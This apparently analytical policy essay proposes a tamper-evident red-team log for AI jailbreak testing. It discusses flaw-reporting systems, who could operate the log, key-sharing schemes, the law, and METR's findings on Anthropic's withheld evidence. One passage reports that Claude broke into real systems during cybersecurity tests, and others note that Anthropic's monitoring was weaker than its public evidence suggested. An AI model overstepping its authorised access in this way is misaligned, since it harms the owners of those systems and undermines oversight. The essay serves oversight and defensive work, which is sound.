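The log's operator would follow the example of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. Researchers have wanted something similar for AI for some time. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) asked developers to protect independent researchers and pay for shared reporting systems. According to a Stanford article by Myers, the team planned a prototype website and was discussing a pilot "Disclosure Coordination Center" with partners.

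A reporting website now exists. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms ranged from seven fields to 53, and only three systems let a reporter stay anonymous. Developers explained that they need the model, its version, the access channel and the user's location to repair a fault, but most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. (A log entry needs a system manifest for much the same reason.)

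FLARE-AI asks a few classifying questions and then shows only the fields that apply, between 17 and 30 in total, of which six are compulsory. It produces a machine-readable report that the researcher can download or send to several recipients at once. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that reports can be sent to VINCE, CERT/CC's own platform. Staff there review the report and, if it warrants action, contact the affected developers and vendors. They can also give the flaw a number in the CVE catalogue.

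At its release in July 2026, FLARE-AI delivered reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). It collects flaws that people have found, whereas a red-team log also needs the failed attempts so that readers can calculate a success rate. The two would still work well together, because FLARE-AI reports have a fixed format. A researcher could hash a report with a nonce and put the commitment in a public log before sending the report. If the developer later denied having received it, the log would at least show that the report existed.

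### Four possible operators

A clearing house is one of four kinds of organisation that could run a red-team log. The table shows how each would probably work.

| Operator | Who pays | Who can open sealed records | If the developer objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer | Auditors it has accepted by contract | The record stays shut unless the contract names an arbiter |
| Industry body | Members, through fees | Auditors chosen under common rules | The body can suspend or expel the member |
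| Clearing house | Grants, or contributions from developers | Its own analysts and outside specialists | It can publish what the tester sent, but can't demand the developer's copy |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Officials with security clearance | It can insist only if a law gives it that power |

An industry body is probably the easiest kind of operator to set up. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has already arranged an agreement under which members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share information about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the extent of the agreement's use made public. Akrites, a Linux Foundation project, is a close parallel in software. It passes flaws found with AI to the people who maintain open-source code, and its main platform will be based on VINCE, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites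 to Go Live in September*. But an industry body depends on its members' fees, and it would lose both money and influence if it expelled a large developer.

CERT/CC can put more pressure on a company that objects. Its usual policy is to publish a software flaw 45 days after receiving the report, even if there is no patch. It couldn't simply apply that rule to a jailbreak prompt that still worked, but it could publish the outcome and severity and say that the developer hadn't responded.

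Under the government option proposed by CNAS, CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack, test it on other companies' models, grade it and decide what to make public. They could compare a jailbreak with secret intelligence about real attackers, which no private body can do. But the government was itself a party to the Fable 5 dispute, so if it had also run the log, Anthropic would have had to appeal to the other side in that dispute.

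Government testing can also depend on the developer's consent, and an institute that developers can refuse can't promise a complete log. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AISI.

Who runs the log matters less than who holds the sealed records. Even if Example Labs runs the log itself, it can share control of the records by splitting the encryption key. Suppose the key is the number 7. Someone picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line $f(x) = 7 + 4x$. Example Labs gets the point $f(1) = 11$, the outside firm gets $f(2) = 15$, and a clearing house gets $f(3) = 19$. Any two of them can draw the line and see that it starts at 7. One point alone reveals nothing, because a line passes through it from every possible key. (Real systems use enormous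 numbers and keep only remainders, as in the Pedersen example.)

If Example Labs objects to an audit, the firm and the clearing house can open the record without it, provided the contract allows this. The same two could also leak the record together. Requiring all three key shares would prevent that but would give the developer a veto. Under either rule, the testers will still remember their best prompts. Requiring two of the three shares seems the better choice for most records, with a short period in which the developer can ask an arbiter to stop an opening.

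### What METR found in the withheld material

Developers have good reasons to keep some material private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two: some information would help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The first reason is very strong for a red-team log, because anyone can use a working jailbreak by pasting it. The second is weaker but still applies, because a transcript can reveal a secret system prompt or the abilities of an unreleased model.

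Outsiders have recently been able to compare what a company publishes with what it withholds. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the private version of a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

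The missing examples didn't overturn the conclusion, but they changed the reasons for believing it. This matters because limited ability stops holding as a reason when models improve. The review was fairly light and used only what Anthropic had written, not the underlying data. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it, but did neither.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes another instance from the same report. The public version stated that AI had "not yet" sped up Anthropic's research by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it omitted how close the estimate was to two. In METR's *Review of the "Risks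 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that the risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Preparing records for an outsider can also help the developer find incidents it missed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, staff found a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no others as serious.

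In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess or depend on it for money. In September, METR (2026) assessed the model Claude Mythos 5.1 without payment, although Anthropic could review and edit the summary. Working unpaid protects METR's independence, but someone else has to cover the cost, which would be hard to arrange for a service that audits every developer.

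METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's report. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused because the redacted material could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." The same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. If METR had published a commitment to the unredacted report, the committee could check that any copy it received was complete and unaltered. Whether the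 committee should get a copy is a matter for law or negotiation.

### The law in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have used more than $10^{26}$ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. When they release such a model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify any redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Developers that make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

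The law requires summaries, not a list of attempts. The five-year rule covers what a developer cut from a published document, so it probably doesn't cover a transcript that was never in the document. Developers must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state, but a jailbreak that testers find and that harms nobody would not normally count as one.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version, from June 2025, was closer to what a red-team log needs. It would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests, and to keep these records while the model was in use and for five years afterwards. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to replace much of the text with California's approach.

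The EU goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, the AI Act's term for red-teaming, and to give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds detail to these requirements. Developers that sign it keep descriptions of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. They also publish summaries when this is necessary to deal with the risks, and may leave out sensitive material.

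The code includes a small version of the sampling audit. A developer's report to the AI Office must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. If 1% of the grades were false, five samples would include a false one only about 5% of the time. The developer also draws the samples itself, and without earlier commitments the Office can't tell whether it drew them fairly.

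Signatories also promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow the company's disclosure policy, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms are hard to reconcile with an agreement that keeps jailbreaks secret even after they are fixed, although people who join a bounty programme may not count as evaluators under the code. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out.

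None of these four texts requires tamper-evident records. A developer can comply by keeping ordinary files on its own servers, and a regulator who asks for a transcript in year four has no independent way to tell whether someone has edited it. A single daily commitment would make such edits detectable, and none of the four texts forbids one.

The US executive order of 2 June 2026 is a weaker basis for a log than a statute. An executive order directs federal agencies but can't repeal a state law, and agencies can put new duties on private companies only under powers Congress has already given them. Those powers can be considerable, as the export order against Fable 5 showed, but an agency would still need one that covers test records. Agencies can also make a verifiable log a condition of buying a model.

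Federal law doesn't appear to have displaced the state rules. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but only Congress or a court can set them aside. In late October 2026, Mowshowitz was still discussing a leaked draft bill by Anthropic that would have overridden much state law (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). White's letter of 4 December likewise refers to principles for legislation, not to an act. Example Labs should plan for both the state and EU rules, and keep its records for the longer European period.

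### Lawsuits, silent rivals and small vendors

Suppose Example Labs logs a partial success on EX-0412 and doesn't fix the fault, and a customer is later harmed through the same jailbreak. The customer's lawyers would have a signed, dated entry showing that the company knew. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that such records could help plaintiffs prove negligence. That gives developers a reason to leave jailbreak reports unanswered. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, but it withdrew its support after a public backlash.

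The usual answer is a safe harbour, a rule that protects people who report honestly. Protecting researchers is easier to defend than protecting developers, since it only stops companies from suing people who helped them. Protection for developers needs narrow limits. A 2005 US law is a useful precedent. It keeps the reports that hospitals prepare for patient-safety organisations out of most lawsuits but leaves the patient's medical record available as evidence. A similar rule could protect a developer's severity assessments and repair notes while keeping the transcripts available to the courts.

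Such a rule would need legislation, and a broad version would reward a company for logging a danger and then ignoring it. The log also adds less legal risk than developers may fear, because they already keep test files that a court can order them to hand over. If a company did repair the fault, a dated log is good evidence in its favour.

Competition is a harder problem, because if Example Labs publishes 12 successes in 250 attempts and its rivals publish nothing, a careless customer will conclude that Example-3 is the weakest model. Anthropic has met a mild form of this problem, since it gave METR access and a parliamentary committee is now asking for the rest. Requiring every developer to keep a log would remove the disadvantage of being the only one to publish, but the requirement has to cover the quality of the attacks as well, or the developer that hired the weakest attackers would have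 the best record. Regulators would have to require a shared set of hidden attacks or let someone other than the developer choose the testers. Until then, large customers could ask every bidder for a log, so that a developer that published nothing would at least risk losing business.

Small vendors object that audits take a larger share of their revenue. Storage costs almost nothing, but a 50-hour sampling audit at an assumed $200 an hour costs $10,000. That is 1% of annual revenue for a vendor that earns $1 million and 0.001% for one that earns $1 billion. The vendor also needs a gateway, a contract and someone to answer the auditor's questions.

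A shared service can supply the log, the witnesses, the gateway software and a standard contract, but it can't do much to reduce the hours of reading. A vendor that builds on another company's model could reduce them by citing the developer's log entries for that model and testing only what it has changed, such as the system prompt and the tools. SB 53 exempts firms below a revenue threshold from its heavier duties, and a logging law could do the same, although small vendors can also sell dangerous products. A sensible compromise would exempt small vendors from routine audits but still require them to seal their records, which is cheap and makes a later investigation possible.

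### How long to keep the sealed records

The public entry can stay up permanently because it contains only hashes, dates and grades. Deciding how long to keep the sealed record is harder. Example Labs needs it for audits, for rerunning old attacks after each change, and perhaps for a court. But the risk of theft grows the longer the record is stored, and an old prompt may still work on other models. If the model's weights are public, copies without the latest fixes will remain in circulation indefinitely.

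Keeping sealed transcripts for ten years from the model's release is a reasonable default, because it satisfies both the European code and California's rule. An especially dangerous biology transcript might justify a separate arrangement in which a government laboratory holds the only full copy and Example Labs keeps just the grade and the commitment. Transcripts shouldn't be published automatically when the ten years end. Before releasing any text, someone should test whether the prompt still works on models in use.

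Destruction should not be up to the developer alone. Example Labs could follow these steps.

1. It adds a notice to the log 60 days ahead, listing the entries it intends to destroy.
2. Anyone with a pending claim can ask the arbiter to stop it. In US federal courts, a party that destroys electronic evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit risks serious penalties.
3. An auditor opens a final random sample and publishes the result.
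4. All three holders delete their shares of the key, any plain copies and the nonces, and each signs a statement in the log.

Deleting only one share is not enough, because the other two can still open the record. The nonces must be deleted too, since a thief could use a surviving nonce to prove that a leaked prompt is genuine. Nobody can prove that every copy is gone, but the signed statements make three organisations answerable if one turns up. Setting the deletion schedule before any dispute also makes it harder for Example Labs to pass off a convenient deletion as routine.
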